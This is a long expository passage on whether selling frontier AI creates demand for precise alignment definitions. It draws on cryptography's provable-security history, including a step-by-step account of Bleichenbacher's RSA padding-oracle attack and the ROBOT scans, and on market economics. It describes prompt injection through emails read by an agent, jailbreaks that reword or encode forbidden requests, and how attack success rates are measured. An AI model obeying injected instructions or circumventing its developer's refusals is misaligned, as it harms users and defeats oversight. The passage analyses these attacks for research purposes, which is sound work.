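# Whether frontier AI deployment creates demand for precise alignment definitions

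## What a precise definition is, and what demand for one would look like

AI alignment is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users want it to pursue. It began as a research subject and is now also a commercial one. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and customers use them to handle correspondence, software and money. These customers clearly have an interest in the systems being aligned, but it is much less clear that this interest creates demand for an exact definition of "aligned".

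Cryptography is the usual comparison for alignment. According to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), until about 1982 cryptographers designed a scheme, waited to see whether clever people could break it, and had no other way to gain confidence in it. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali then defined what an encryption scheme has to achieve, and proved that their scheme achieved it if a certain computational problem is hard. Cryptographers call this practice provable security, and by 2004 it accounted for roughly half of the papers at the field's main conferences. Commercial use is often partly credited with bringing the practice into products. If that credit is deserved, selling AI might also push alignment toward precise definitions. Checking whether it does requires first knowing what a precise definition contains and what people commonly accept in place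 of one.

### Description and definition

A message authentication code (MAC) is a method for computing a short tag that a sender attaches to a message. It lets the recipient check who sent the message. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, uses almost that sentence as his example of "a description, not a definition". The sentence is true and tells a newcomer what a MAC is for, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular MAC is good.

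Suppose Alice instructs her bank to pay $100 to Charlie, an example from a set of university course slides titled *Message Authentication*. Eve controls the line between them and would like the bank to read "Eve" for "Charlie", or $1,000 for $100. Alice and the bank share a secret key K. Alice sends the message M with the tag T = MAC(K, M), and the bank recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Bellare and Rogaway, in their lecture-notes chapter *Message Authentication*, define the security of such a scheme through a game:

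1. Draw a key K at random and keep it from the adversary, which is an algorithm A.
2. Give A a tagging oracle, a box that returns the correct tag for any message A submits. A may choose each message in the light of the earlier answers.
3. Give A a verification oracle, a box that takes a message and a tag and answers 1 if the tag is correct for that message and 0 if it is not.
4. A wins if the verification oracle ever answers 1 for a message that A had not already submitted to the tagging oracle.

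The advantage of A is the probability that it wins, Adv(A) = Pr[A wins], over the random choice of the key and any coin flips A makes. An advantage near 1 means A has broken the scheme. A scheme counts as secure if the advantage is small for every adversary with a practical amount of computing time and number of queries.

Bellare and Rogaway let the user decide how small an attacker's chance of success must be, a choice typical of the style that became known as practice-oriented provable security. That chance is never zero, because an attacker can always guess. Against a tag of ℓ bits, q guesses succeed with probability q/2^ℓ, so a million guesses succeed about once in 4,000 attempts against a 32-bit tag and about once in 10^18 against an 80-bit tag. The definition specifies which probability to measure, and a bank can choose how high a probability it will accept.

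The adversary may have any message it likes tagged. This rule is generous so that a scheme that survives the game should also survive in applications its designer never thought about. A tag on gibberish counts as a forgery, because the designer cannot know which strings will mean something to some future receiver. Replaying an old message does not count, even though a replayed payment order would cost Alice money. Bellare and Rogaway leave replay out because a separate mechanism, such as a counter, can deal with it, and the problem is simpler without it. A definition may therefore omit a real harm, but the omission is explicit, so a buyer can see what else to arrange.

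The game can expose flaws in a proposed scheme that don't depend on any weakness in its cipher. Suppose a scheme splits the message into blocks, enciphers each block under K, and combines the results by exclusive-or. Any string combined with itself this way gives all zeros, so every message made of the same block twice has the tag zero. An adversary can submit such a message with a zero tag and win with probability 1 without querying the tagging oracle. Numbering the blocks before enciphering them stops this attack, but an adversary can then request tags for three related messages and combine them into a valid tag for a fourth, again with probability 1.

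A designer can also use the game to show that a scheme meets the definition, which no number of failed attacks would establish. Bellare and Rogaway prove that any forger's advantage is at most the advantage of some comparably fast algorithm at telling the tagging function from a random function, plus the small term for lucky guesses. If no practical algorithm can tell the two apart, every practical forger's advantage is small.

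Definitions are useful even to people who don't write proofs. In *An Obsession with Definitions*, Rogaway (2019) recalls breaking an encryption mode from the US National Security Agency within minutes, while reading the specification. (His earlier accounts say "a couple of hours" and "less than a day".) The agency had said the mode took a year and a half of work. Rogaway says he is not a skilled codebreaker and attributes his success to knowing the definition the mode was supposed to satisfy. This is his own account, though he reports that other researchers also broke the mode right away.

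### An alignment statement under the same test

The forgery game specifies the system, the attacker's powers, the event that counts as failure, and the measure. From here on, a "precise definition" is a statement that fixes all four, so that someone can show whether a design meets it. A typical statement of alignment, "The assistant does what the user intends", falls well short of this standard.

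| Part | Forgery game | "The assistant does what the user intends" |
|---|---|---|
| System | One tagging function and one secret key | Perhaps the model alone, perhaps the model with its instructions, filters and tools |
| Powers of the attacker or environment | Choose messages, see their tags, test guesses, all in counted numbers | Unstated |
| Failure | A correct tag on a new message | A mismatch with an intention that the user may never have spelled out |
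| Measure | Probability of winning | None: "does" could mean always, usually or on average |

The row on powers has become harder to fill in since language models turned into agents, systems that act through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize the unread messages in an inbox. The model writes a short program to fetch the messages, and a second call to the model summarizes them. Anyone who can email the user can therefore get text into the model's input. If that text contains an instruction and the agent obeys it as though the user had given it, the sender has carried out a prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for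 instance by rewording a forbidden request or encoding it in an unusual format. A statement about "what the user intends" might cover the email case, but it gives the wrong answer in a jailbreak because the user's intention is the problem.

Recent research papers have not settled how to define alignment precisely. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) defines it as a way of operating in which the system processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. This is tidier than the everyday statement, but it depends on what counts as "acceptable", and Vassilev notes that there is no universal definition of good and bad behaviour for language models.

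Villa and colleagues get further by defining a game. The rules specify whether the adversary can see the model, tamper with the training data, plant text in the material the model reads, or only send queries. The adversary picks a prompt and its surrounding context, the system returns a result, and the adversary wins if a true-or-false test, φ, is false for that prompt, context and result. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus the rate at which the system fails without an attacker. The game also rules out trivial wins, much as Bellare and Rogaway set replay aside. For example, an attacker who has trained the model to say that elephants can fly does not win by then asking it whether they can.

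The definition therefore specifies the system, the powers and the measure, but leaves somebody else to define the failure event φ, which stands for "helpful and harmless". Villa and colleagues hold that for a general-purpose system neither correctness nor usefulness can be "algorithmically defined". They give the example of an assistant that, when the user asks about the next meeting, replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. They can still prove results without defining φ, for example that a component that proposes answers and a component that filters them, each secure for its own criterion, together make a system secure for both. A customer who wanted to know whether a given product was aligned would first have to define φ.

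Villa and colleagues argue by example that φ resists definition but do not prove it, and the history of cryptography is a reason for some caution about the claim. Practitioners had wanted encryption that protects both secrecy and authenticity for decades before anyone defined the combination around 2000, and Rogaway thinks the main reason for the delay was that nobody had noticed there was anything to define. Alignment researchers may be overlooking something similar. However, the forgery game became exact by removing meaning from the failure event, so a new message with a correct tag is a forgery whatever it means. It is hard to see how to do the same for "what the user intends", where meaning is most of the content.

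### What people accept instead

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, or some similar figure. The tasks and the scoring are exact, which can make the score look like a precise definition. But how much we can conclude from it depends on construct validity, the degree to which the score is evidence about the thing we care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examines this property in a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, and warns that where validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". Even where validity is high, a benchmark covers only the inputs somebody chose to include, whereas a forger attacking a cryptographic scheme may choose any message.

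An attack success rate looks more like the forger's advantage, since it also measures how often an attacker wins. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this resemblance can mislead. They examine an earlier comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, in which one method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the other on 31%. The method with the 89% rate drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the other drew only one. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so the two percentages measure different things. In their own test, they sent a smaller version of the same model 160 requests with no jailbreak, drew 50 responses to each at a setting that makes responses more random, and obtained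 at least one success on 83% of the requests.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also distorts the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

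Their remedy is to state, before measuring anything, which responses count as undesirable, what range of harmful requests is of interest, and under what conditions the attacker works. That is most of a precise definition, and a success rate measured against it would estimate something definite. The estimate would still cover only the attacks somebody tried, whereas the forgery game covers every adversary within a budget. A definition can also be exact without being relevant. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

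A process standard is a rule about how the developer works. It might require the company to test each model before release, keep records of the results and name a responsible officer. An auditor can check these steps, and they may well make products safer. But a company could fully comply and still ship a message authentication code (MAC) that anyone can forge, because the rule doesn't specify what attacks the MAC must withstand.

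### Properties of the interface and properties of the model

Some properties of an AI product are easier to define exactly than others. A hospital may need every response from a model to be a form with a date, a patient number and a dose, each in a set format. Ordinary software can check this and block any response that fails, without any information about why the model produced it. Such a requirement is an interface property, meaning that it concerns what enters or leaves the model. Limits on which tools an agent may call are also interface properties, as are some security guarantees that sound more ambitious, such as noninterference, which requires that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret data.

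Honesty is an alignment property, meaning that it concerns what the model tries to do. A format checker will pass the hospital's form if every field is correctly formatted, even if the model has filled in a dose it has reason to think is wrong.

Staying within authorized scope falls between the two. If the scope is a list (these folders, this calendar, no outgoing mail), outside software can enforce it, and staying in scope is a property of the interface. If the scope is "whatever the task reasonably requires", no list captures it, and the agent has to judge. Attempts to turn that judgement into a list tend to move it somewhere else. Villa and colleagues discuss Progent, a system that checks an agent's actions against a written policy and lets the user's prompts update that policy. They worry that users will make the policy more permissive, and suggest having a second AI component vet each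 proposed update. The policy would then be enforced exactly, but an AI system would again be deciding what it should allow.

### Recognizing demand

Rogaway advises, "If you want to make a definition of value, you need a market." By a market he means a community that wants the notion defined and will use the result, and he measures a definition's worth by how many people and papers take it up. That community can include paying customers but doesn't have to. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, have an admired definition that thousands of articles cite, but Rogaway judged in his 2012 essay that the traditional form had had little effect on practice. A precise definition can therefore exist without commercial demand. Practitioners can also want something for years without getting a definition of it, as the long wait for a definition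 of authenticated encryption suggests.

For any supposed source of demand, whether a customer, an insurer, a court or a regulator, four questions need an answer.

- **Who asks?** A researcher who calls for definitions is evidence of research interest. A buyer who makes a contract depend on one is evidence of commercial demand.
- **Do they ask for a property or for a substitute?** "The agent must never send data to an address outside this list" is a request for a property, even in loose wording. "The agent must score above 90% on this test" is a request for a score.
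- **Did a definition result?** Strong demand for safety may end in a patch, a new filter or a longer questionnaire, and leave no statement that a design could be shown to meet.
- **Is it an interface property or an alignment property?** Customers who obtain an exact guarantee about output format have shown that buyers can get exactness from an AI vendor. They have not obtained a definition of honesty, and may never have asked for one.

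## The historical record: did online commerce demand provable cryptography?

Provable security dates from about 1982, before online commerce began. Netscape released Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the ancestor of the encryption in today's web browsers, in 1995, according to *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018). Commerce therefore didn't produce the idea of provable security, but it may have brought it into products. In that case, we would expect companies and standards bodies to have chosen a scheme with a proof whenever a practical one was available, but they didn't do so for most of the first twenty years of online commerce.

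### Two hats at IBM

After graduate school at MIT, Rogaway and Mihir Bellare went to work at IBM. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) recalls expecting to spend two or three years teaching the new science to practitioners, whose companies would then turn it into products. He found nobody at IBM doing anything of the kind. Practitioners were busy with problems that theorists had never heard of, and researchers who knew both fields kept them separate, which he and Bellare called the two-hat approach. These researchers wrote papers for theory conferences, but when they designed or attacked real systems they worked by intuition, without first stating what the systems had to achieve.

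The first system people asked Rogaway about was Kerberos, an authentication service from MIT. In Kerberos, three parties exchange six messages so that two of them, who had no key in common, share a temporary one. Rogaway had just come from MIT but had never heard of it, since no cryptographer there had worked on it. He and Bellare read every paper they could find and found no definition of the goal. One of the papers, by Bill Bryant, was a play in four acts. A developer called Athena proposes a protocol, Euripides breaks it, and she revises it. They repeat this until Euripides has no more complaints and Kerberos is complete. Cryptographers had worked the same way before 1982.

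Rogaway became convinced that IBM and its partners in the Open Software Foundation, an industry consortium, were spending huge sums on a protocol without foundations. He told Jeff Schiller, a leading figure behind Kerberos, that even if the encryption met Goldwasser and Micali's definition, the protocol might be trivial to break, because encryption was the wrong tool for establishing who someone is. Schiller apparently telephoned Micali, Rogaway's former teacher, to ask "what kind of lunatic he had trained". This story comes from one participant, writing many years later. Still, the spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that money creates demand for definitions. IBM was willing to pay for an authentication service, but it accepted one that had only survived its designers' own attacks.

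Kerberos was too complicated for a first attempt, so Bellare and Rogaway took up a simpler problem that Ray Bird and colleagues at IBM had just described. In it, two parties who already share a key confirm each other's identity. Bird and colleagues had considered attacks that mix messages from several sessions, but had offered no definition of security. Bellare and Rogaway supplied one. In their definition, the adversary carries every message between the parties and may alter any of them. It may also obtain the keys of some sessions and all the secrets of some parties. It then picks a session whose key it has not obtained in either of these ways, and receives either the real key or a random one. Its advantage is how much better than chance it can tell which key it received.

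A company's engineers had provided the problem, but Rogaway reports that the solution took years to catch on, because theorists found the problem alien and practitioners felt the same way about definitions and proofs. Researchers later used the model to analyse or refine Kerberos itself, the remote-login protocol SSH, and Transport Layer Security (TLS), the successor to SSL.

### What a customer could have had

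Practitioners were indifferent to definitions even though definitions had something to offer them. The CBC-MAC builds a message authentication code from a block cipher, which enciphers short blocks of fixed length. It enciphers the first block of the message, combines the result with the next block by exclusive-or, enciphers that, and so on until the last output, which is the tag. Standards bodies had widely adopted the method before anyone proved that it worked.

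In 1994 Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway found a proof, for the case where all messages have the same length. Suppose an attacker sees tags on q messages, each m blocks long, and the cipher works on blocks of n bits. In the forgery game, the attacker's chance of success then satisfies

forgery chance ≤ insecurity of the cipher + 2m²q²/2ⁿ

where the cipher's insecurity is the advantage of a comparably fast algorithm at telling it from a random permutation. Rogaway works out a case with AES, the current standard cipher, whose blocks are 128 bits. A message of 1 kilobyte has 64 blocks, or 2^6, and a billion messages is about 2^30. The extra term is therefore about 2 × (2^36)²/2^128, which is 2^−55, or one chance in 36 quadrillion.

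A customer can use the same formula to work out how many messages a key can safely authenticate. The older DES cipher has 64-bit blocks, so a 1-kilobyte message has 128 of them. After a million messages the extra term is about 1 in 560, which a bank might consider too risky. After a billion messages it exceeds 1, so the proof no longer guarantees anything, and the bank should have changed its key long before. The condition on message length also matters, because the CBC-MAC is insecure when lengths vary.

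### How error messages broke RSA encryption

These episodes mostly concern corporate computing before the web. TLS is a better test of the premise because it arose from online commerce. Van der Merwe writes that the growing need to support e-commerce led the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, to take on SSL in 1996. TLS 1.0 followed in 1999.

In the key exchange that early versions of TLS relied on, the browser picks a secret and encrypts it with the server's public RSA key. Both sides then derive their session keys from the secret. RSA encrypts a number m by computing c = m^e mod N, where e and N are public. This is weak on its own, so an industry standard called PKCS #1 specified padding for the message. In version 1.5, the padded message begins with the bytes 00 and 02, continues with random non-zero bytes and a single zero byte, and ends with the secret.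 According to *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (Pointcheval, 2002), the format seemed intuitively adequate but had no proof of security.

Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen ciphertext attacks against protocols*, showed that an attacker can undo the encryption if the server reveals one bit of information about each message it receives, namely whether the padding was correct. Web servers did reveal this, by returning a specific error when it was wrong. The attack proceeds as follows:

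1. The attacker records the ciphertext c from someone else's connection.
2. The attacker chooses a number s and computes c′ = c·s^e mod N. Because RSA preserves multiplication, c′ decrypts to ms mod N, even though the attacker knows neither m nor the private key.
3. The attacker opens a new connection and sends c′ to the server, which decrypts it and checks the padding. Usually the result doesn't start with 00 02, and the server reports an error.
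4. For some s, the server gives a different response. The attacker now knows that ms mod N lies between 2B and 3B, where B = 2^(8(ℓ−2)) and ℓ is the length of N in bytes. This rules out most values of m.
5. The attacker repeats the process with new values of s until only one m remains, and reads the secret from it.

Bleichenbacher estimated that his attack would take about a million queries. Later researchers reduced the average to about 10,000 for servers whose responses reveal the most. The attacker can also get the server's signature on a chosen message by starting from that message instead of a recorded ciphertext.

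Cryptographers already had a definition that covered this attack. Security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, which dates from the early 1990s, requires that an adversary who can have any ciphertext decrypted except the target still can't learn a single bit about the target's contents. Bleichenbacher needed only to know whether decryption had worked, which is less information than the full decryptions this adversary receives.

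### The proof in the standard and the patch in the product

A scheme designed with proofs in mind was also available, Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP), which Bellare and Rogaway had published in 1994. According to Pointcheval, it was the only efficient RSA encryption scheme with a claim to provable security at the time of Bleichenbacher's attack. Version 2.0 of PKCS #1 added it. Pointcheval writes that standards bodies "suddenly became aware of the importance of formal security arguments". So far, these events are what the premise predicts.

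The designers of TLS, however, kept the old padding and tried to hide the error. A TLS 1.0 server that finds bad padding should generate a random secret and continue. The connection then fails at a later step, just as it would if an attacker's padding happened to be right. The TLS 1.1 and 1.2 specifications acknowledge that OAEP is more secure but keep the old format for compatibility with earlier versions.

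The patch soon needed further changes. Vlastimil Klíma, Ondrej Pokorný and Tomáš Rosa found that a check on the protocol's version number could give the attacker the same kind of information as the padding error. An attacker might also be able to time how long the server took to generate the random secret. The designers revised the instructions in TLS 1.1, and by TLS 1.2 the specification offered two alternative procedures, each with variants.

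Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, tested how well this worked in practice. They sent each server five encrypted messages, one correct and the other four with the wrong opening bytes, a misplaced zero byte, no zero byte, or the wrong version number. A properly patched server gives the same response to all five. When a server's responses matched, they repeated the test without the final messages of the handshake, because some servers responded differently only when those messages were missing. They compared error codes, dropped connections, timeouts and duplicated errors, and retested apparent failures to rule out network trouble.

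In November 2017, Böck and colleagues scanned the million most popular domains and found 27,965 of them vulnerable, or 2.8%, including 27 of the top 100. They call these figures rough estimates, and the top-100 count includes sites, such as Facebook, that earlier scans had found vulnerable and whose owners had since fixed them. The researchers had produced a signature with the private key of Facebook's web certificate. Facebook issued a fix within a week, but the test with withheld messages showed that it was incomplete, and a second fix took another week. PayPal's main site was among the most exposed because it supported only the RSA key exchange, so an attacker who had recorded its traffic could have decrypted it later.

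The scan measured exposure, not theft. The most popular sites were roughly ten times as likely to be vulnerable as the list as a whole. Böck and colleagues attribute this to equipment from F5, a vendor common among large sites. Most other servers used the free OpenSSL library, which had implemented the patch correctly. The companies with the most to lose had bought commercial products, and several vendors had evidently not tested theirs against a 19-year-old attack. If large customers had insisted on a proof, or even on that test, this probably would not have happened.

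RSA padding was one of several such cases. In 1995 Rogaway pointed out a weakness in a way of chaining encrypted messages together. The designers of TLS adopted the method in version 1.0 in 1999 and removed it in version 1.1 in 2006, but many servers still supported the old version when hackers turned the weakness into a working attack called BEAST in 2011. Many sites responded by switching to the RC4 cipher, which also had known flaws. Researchers published attacks on RC4 in TLS in 2013, and in February 2015 about three quarters of some 150,000 surveyed sites still accepted it. Van der Merwe concludes that the TLS community seemed to need working attacks before it would act. She allows that change was difficult because the systems were numerous and varied, and their operators updated them slowly.

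### How much was the proof worth?

The designers' reluctance looks more reasonable in light of what happened to OAEP. OAEP combines the message m with a random string r, using two hash functions G and H, to make two halves:

s = (m ‖ 0…0) ⊕ G(r) and t = r ⊕ H(s)

An encryption function f then enciphers s and t together. Cryptographers widely believed that the scheme was secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack for any f that is hard to invert. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that this was unlikely to be provable. He considered a function that leaves s readable and enciphers only t, in a way that lets anyone flip chosen bits of t without decrypting it. The function is still hard to invert because t stays hidden. But an attacker can flip bits of s and change t to match, so that r stays the same and the result is a valid ciphertext for a slightly altered message. The attacker then asks for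 the decryption of that ciphertext and undoes the alteration to recover the original message.

RSA doesn't leave s readable, and Pointcheval and three colleagues soon used this to repair the proof. They showed that OAEP is secure if f hides s on its own, and that RSA does so if it is hard to invert at all. But their bound was loose, and Pointcheval calculates that it is meaningful only for keys longer than 4,096 bits. For 1,024-bit keys, the minimum that experts then recommended, it rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2^40 steps, and computers of the time could easily run more than that. Nobody had found a practical attack, but the proof did not rule one out. For about three years, the PKCS #1 standard had included OAEP as the provably secure choice when no one had proved that it met the accepted definition. Adopters apparently gave more weight to OAEP's reputation for having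 a proof than to checking what the proof established.

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have made a broader case against relying on such proofs. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is of limited relevance to cryptography and often misleads. At least one practitioner welcomed the paper in a blog post, Financial Cryptography's *Hubristic Cryptography* (2004). The post described designers and programmers as bypassing the proofs and coding what they can. In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the definitions themselves leave out many kinds of attack. The journal published that paper although both referees reported very unfavourably on it.

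Perhaps the best example in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) concerns Bluetooth pairing. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with coordinates x and y. Both devices then display a six-digit check number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Yehuda Lindell published a proof in 2009 that this method was secure, but Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the method nine years later. Lindell's proof treated a point as a single object and assumed that the check number depended on all of it, but real devices calculated the number from the x-coordinates alone. An attacker between the devices could therefore set both y-coordinates to zero without changing either check number. A quarter of the time, both devices would end up with zero as their secret key.

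OAEP had a similar gap. In 2001 James Manger showed that an attacker could decrypt messages by observing how an OAEP implementation rejects bad ciphertexts, for instance through its error messages or response times. The security definition doesn't let the adversary measure time. A version of TLS with OAEP might well have needed patching too, though van der Merwe still judges that it would have been more secure against Bleichenbacher's attack and any foreseeable variant. By the time TLS 1.1 appeared, the PKCS #1 standard included precautions against Manger's attack.

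The cryptographer Jonathan Katz replied to this line of criticism that rejecting cryptographic proofs for falling short of pure mathematics is "snobbery at its purest". Koblitz and Menezes quote the remark and accept the point. They grant that proofs make authors precise and rule out whole classes of attack, leaving testers to concentrate on the rest. They also note that an obstacle in a proof can expose a real weakness in the design. Their objection is therefore much more a reason to ask whether a definition matches the deployed system than to do without one. Someone could have found the Bluetooth flaw by comparing the written model with the product, but the original PKCS #1 padding had no model to compare.

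### Analysis before release

When the IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014, its working group moved from a cycle of "design-release-break-patch" to one of "design-break-fix-release", as van der Merwe describes them in a chapter based on a paper she wrote with Kenneth Paterson. The group published successive drafts and invited researchers to analyse them. It removed the RSA key exchange altogether, so TLS never adopted OAEP. It also removed RC4 and the older encryption modes, and permitted only authenticated encryption, which protects both secrecy and authenticity.

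Rogaway's account of authenticated encryption shows how practice can shape a definition without anyone asking for one. In 1997 he, Bellare and two colleagues defined shared-key encryption only in terms of secrecy, and required the sender to supply fresh random bits. Users, including the designers of Kerberos, assumed that encryption would also reveal tampering. They also needed to authenticate message headers that had to stay readable in transit, and they routinely failed to generate good randomness. Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and his colleagues rewrote the definition to suit these users. The new version covers authenticity and readable headers, and requires the sender to supply only a value that never repeats, such as a counter.

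The new cycle caught a flaw during the drafting. Cas Cremers, van der Merwe and colleagues used an automated prover to show that the tenth draft met its main goals. They then added a feature that they expected the working group to adopt, and found an attack on it. The feature would let a browser's user authenticate after the connection was running. The eleventh draft introduced it with a fix. Van der Merwe took part in the process she describes, but the sequence of drafts supports her account.

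She and Paterson explain the change by better analysis tools, greater academic involvement and different incentives. The state of the tools affects how we should read the earlier history. The IETF released TLS 1.2 in 2008, and an early analysis of the protocol from that year covered only key exchange without authentication. By 2012 researchers had a model that could handle some of the real key exchanges, but even the proofs that followed did not account for an attack, published in 2014, that exploited the interaction between different kinds of handshake. The designers of the early versions could not have obtained a proof of the whole protocol, so their failure to demand one is weak evidence that they didn't want one. Their decision not to use OAEP is better evidence, because OAEP was available.

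Before TLS 1.3, researchers earned the most recognition by breaking protocols that millions of people used. With TLS 1.3, they could publish in leading venues by analysing a draft, and most of the published analyses were favourable. The working group also made design choices that simplified the proofs, such as cleanly separating key agreement from data encryption.

Customers hardly figure in this explanation. Van der Merwe does describe commercial pressure, but it was for speed. In 2013 two Google engineers, Adam Langley and Wan-Teh Chang, presented a protocol that could send data without first waiting for a reply, and the TLS working group came under pressure to shorten its own handshake. TLS 1.3 therefore has a fast mode with a weaker guarantee, in which an attacker can replay the first data a browser sends. The specification states this limitation and leaves applications to deal with it.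 The definitions made clear exactly what protection was given up for speed.

Commerce helped bring provable schemes into use, but less directly than the premise suggests. It gave researchers problems they would not have invented, such as Bird's at IBM. It also made TLS so widespread that attacks on it were worth publishing. Van der Merwe describes few papers before a series of striking attacks between 2009 and 2012, and many after. Researchers later extended the techniques in those papers to analyse TLS 1.3. Finally, commerce supplied adopters. By 2018, 23 years after the first release of SSL, every modern browser preferred authenticated encryption, which van der Merwe credits to the long line of attacks on the alternatives.

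This route depended on attacks whose success nobody could dispute, such as recovering a password or signing a message with Facebook's key. Researchers and vendors could therefore agree on what a definition had to exclude. When an AI assistant does something its user didn't want, people may not even agree that it has failed.

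## Economic theory: when buyers pay for a guarantee

A company that buys an authentication service or an AI agent usually can't tell how secure it is. Economists have studied markets with this problem since 1970, and their work helps explain when a buyer will pay extra for a guarantee and when anyone will pay to work out what it should say.

### When only the seller knows the quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) models used cars whose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars have the same price p, and only owners whose cars are worth less than p offer them. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than p at any price, so nobody buys.

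*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applies the idea to computer security with simpler numbers. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who know only these proportions will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a vendor who spends more on a sound design can't charge more for it if every competitor makes the same claims.

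The model also suggests that demand for definitions could come from sellers of good products. The owner of a good car would pay to prove its quality. Akerlof lists institutions that help, such as guarantees, brand names and licences, and remarks that business suffers where guarantees are "indefinite". An AI vendor with a sound design should therefore want an exact statement that its rivals can't truthfully make.

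A buyer might settle for a certificate, though. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure products. Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products it planned to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, and so has a reason to look for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of the results satisfactory. He adds that a certificate can harm users, because a court may be less willing to order disclosure of a certified product's documentation after someone forges a user's digital signature.

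Akerlof's model also assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this for security, arguing that vendors are as ill-informed as their customers. The post cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey is evidence that buyers are ignorant, but the post concedes that it doesn't settle whether sellers are too. The objection looks stronger for AI. A used-car seller has driven the car for years, whereas an AI developer has no reliable way to find out what a trained model tries to do. A vendor may not know that its model is well aligned, and so may not be looking for a way to prove it.

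### When use does not reveal the quality

Buyers can judge clothes before they pay and wine after they drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for products whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists use the term in two ways. One covers purchases where the buyer may not know what he needs but can tell afterwards whether it worked, such as a car repair. The other covers purchases where the buyer knows what she wants but may never find out whether she got it, such as tuna caught without harm to dolphins.

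Interface properties and alignment properties fall roughly at opposite ends of this classification. A customer can check the format of an agent's output during a trial. Honesty is more like the dolphin-friendly tuna, because customers usually ask questions they can't answer themselves, so they can't recognize every false answer. Resistance to prompt injection may belong there too. A vulnerable agent looks the same as a resistant one until an attack occurs, and even then a theft of data may leave no sign.

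This weakens the simplest way to enforce quality, which is to stop buying. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyse markets in which no court enforces contracts and sellers keep their promises only because disappointed customers would leave. This mechanism suits qualities that are hard to write into a contract, such as the taste of a hamburger, and nobody has to define them. But it works only if customers notice when the quality is lower than promised.

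Dulleck and colleagues compared several remedies in an experiment with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment but didn't know which. The seller knew, and chose what to supply and what to charge. In some versions the seller was liable and had to supply a treatment that solved the buyer's problem. In others the treatment was verifiable, so the seller could supply too little but had to charge the price of whatever it supplied. In theory, either rule is enough to make sellers supply the right treatment. A seller who must bill truthfully can set prices that earn the same margin on both treatments, which leaves no reason to supply the wrong one. In the experiment, liability made a large difference and verifiability at best a small one. Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it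 did not make the market more efficient.

A precise definition is closer to verifiability than to liability. It lets customers confirm which property a system has, but not whether that property is the one they need. The experiment suggests that customers gain more when the seller is liable for the outcome. However, the experimenters could enforce liability only because their rules fixed what each buyer needed. A court deciding whether an agent's behaviour was good enough would need some statement of what "good enough" means, so liability might create demand for definitions.

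*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental market for AI systems. In one task, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and could delegate each judgement to one of ten systems, some of them poor. Each system had one score for accuracy and another for data quality, which represented how well it would generalize. Participants who saw neither score delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants only the accuracy score improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of poor systems. Participants who saw both scores avoided the poor systems, but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

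One incomplete score therefore gave buyers much of the benefit, which is a reason to doubt that real buyers will insist on a precise definition of alignment. But the score helped because the experimenters had made it informative about quality, and Erlei and colleagues did not include alignment with human values in their measure.

### The loss at which a guarantee pays

Suppose that a company uses an agent to answer correspondence and pay invoices, and that this work is worth $1 million a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) In each half of the year there is a 10% chance that an attacker gets the agent to send money or data to the wrong place, at a cost of L dollars. The company can accept the risk or choose one of two protections:

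- A patch costs $10,000 a year. It cuts the chance of failure to 2% for six months, after which attackers have found a way round it.
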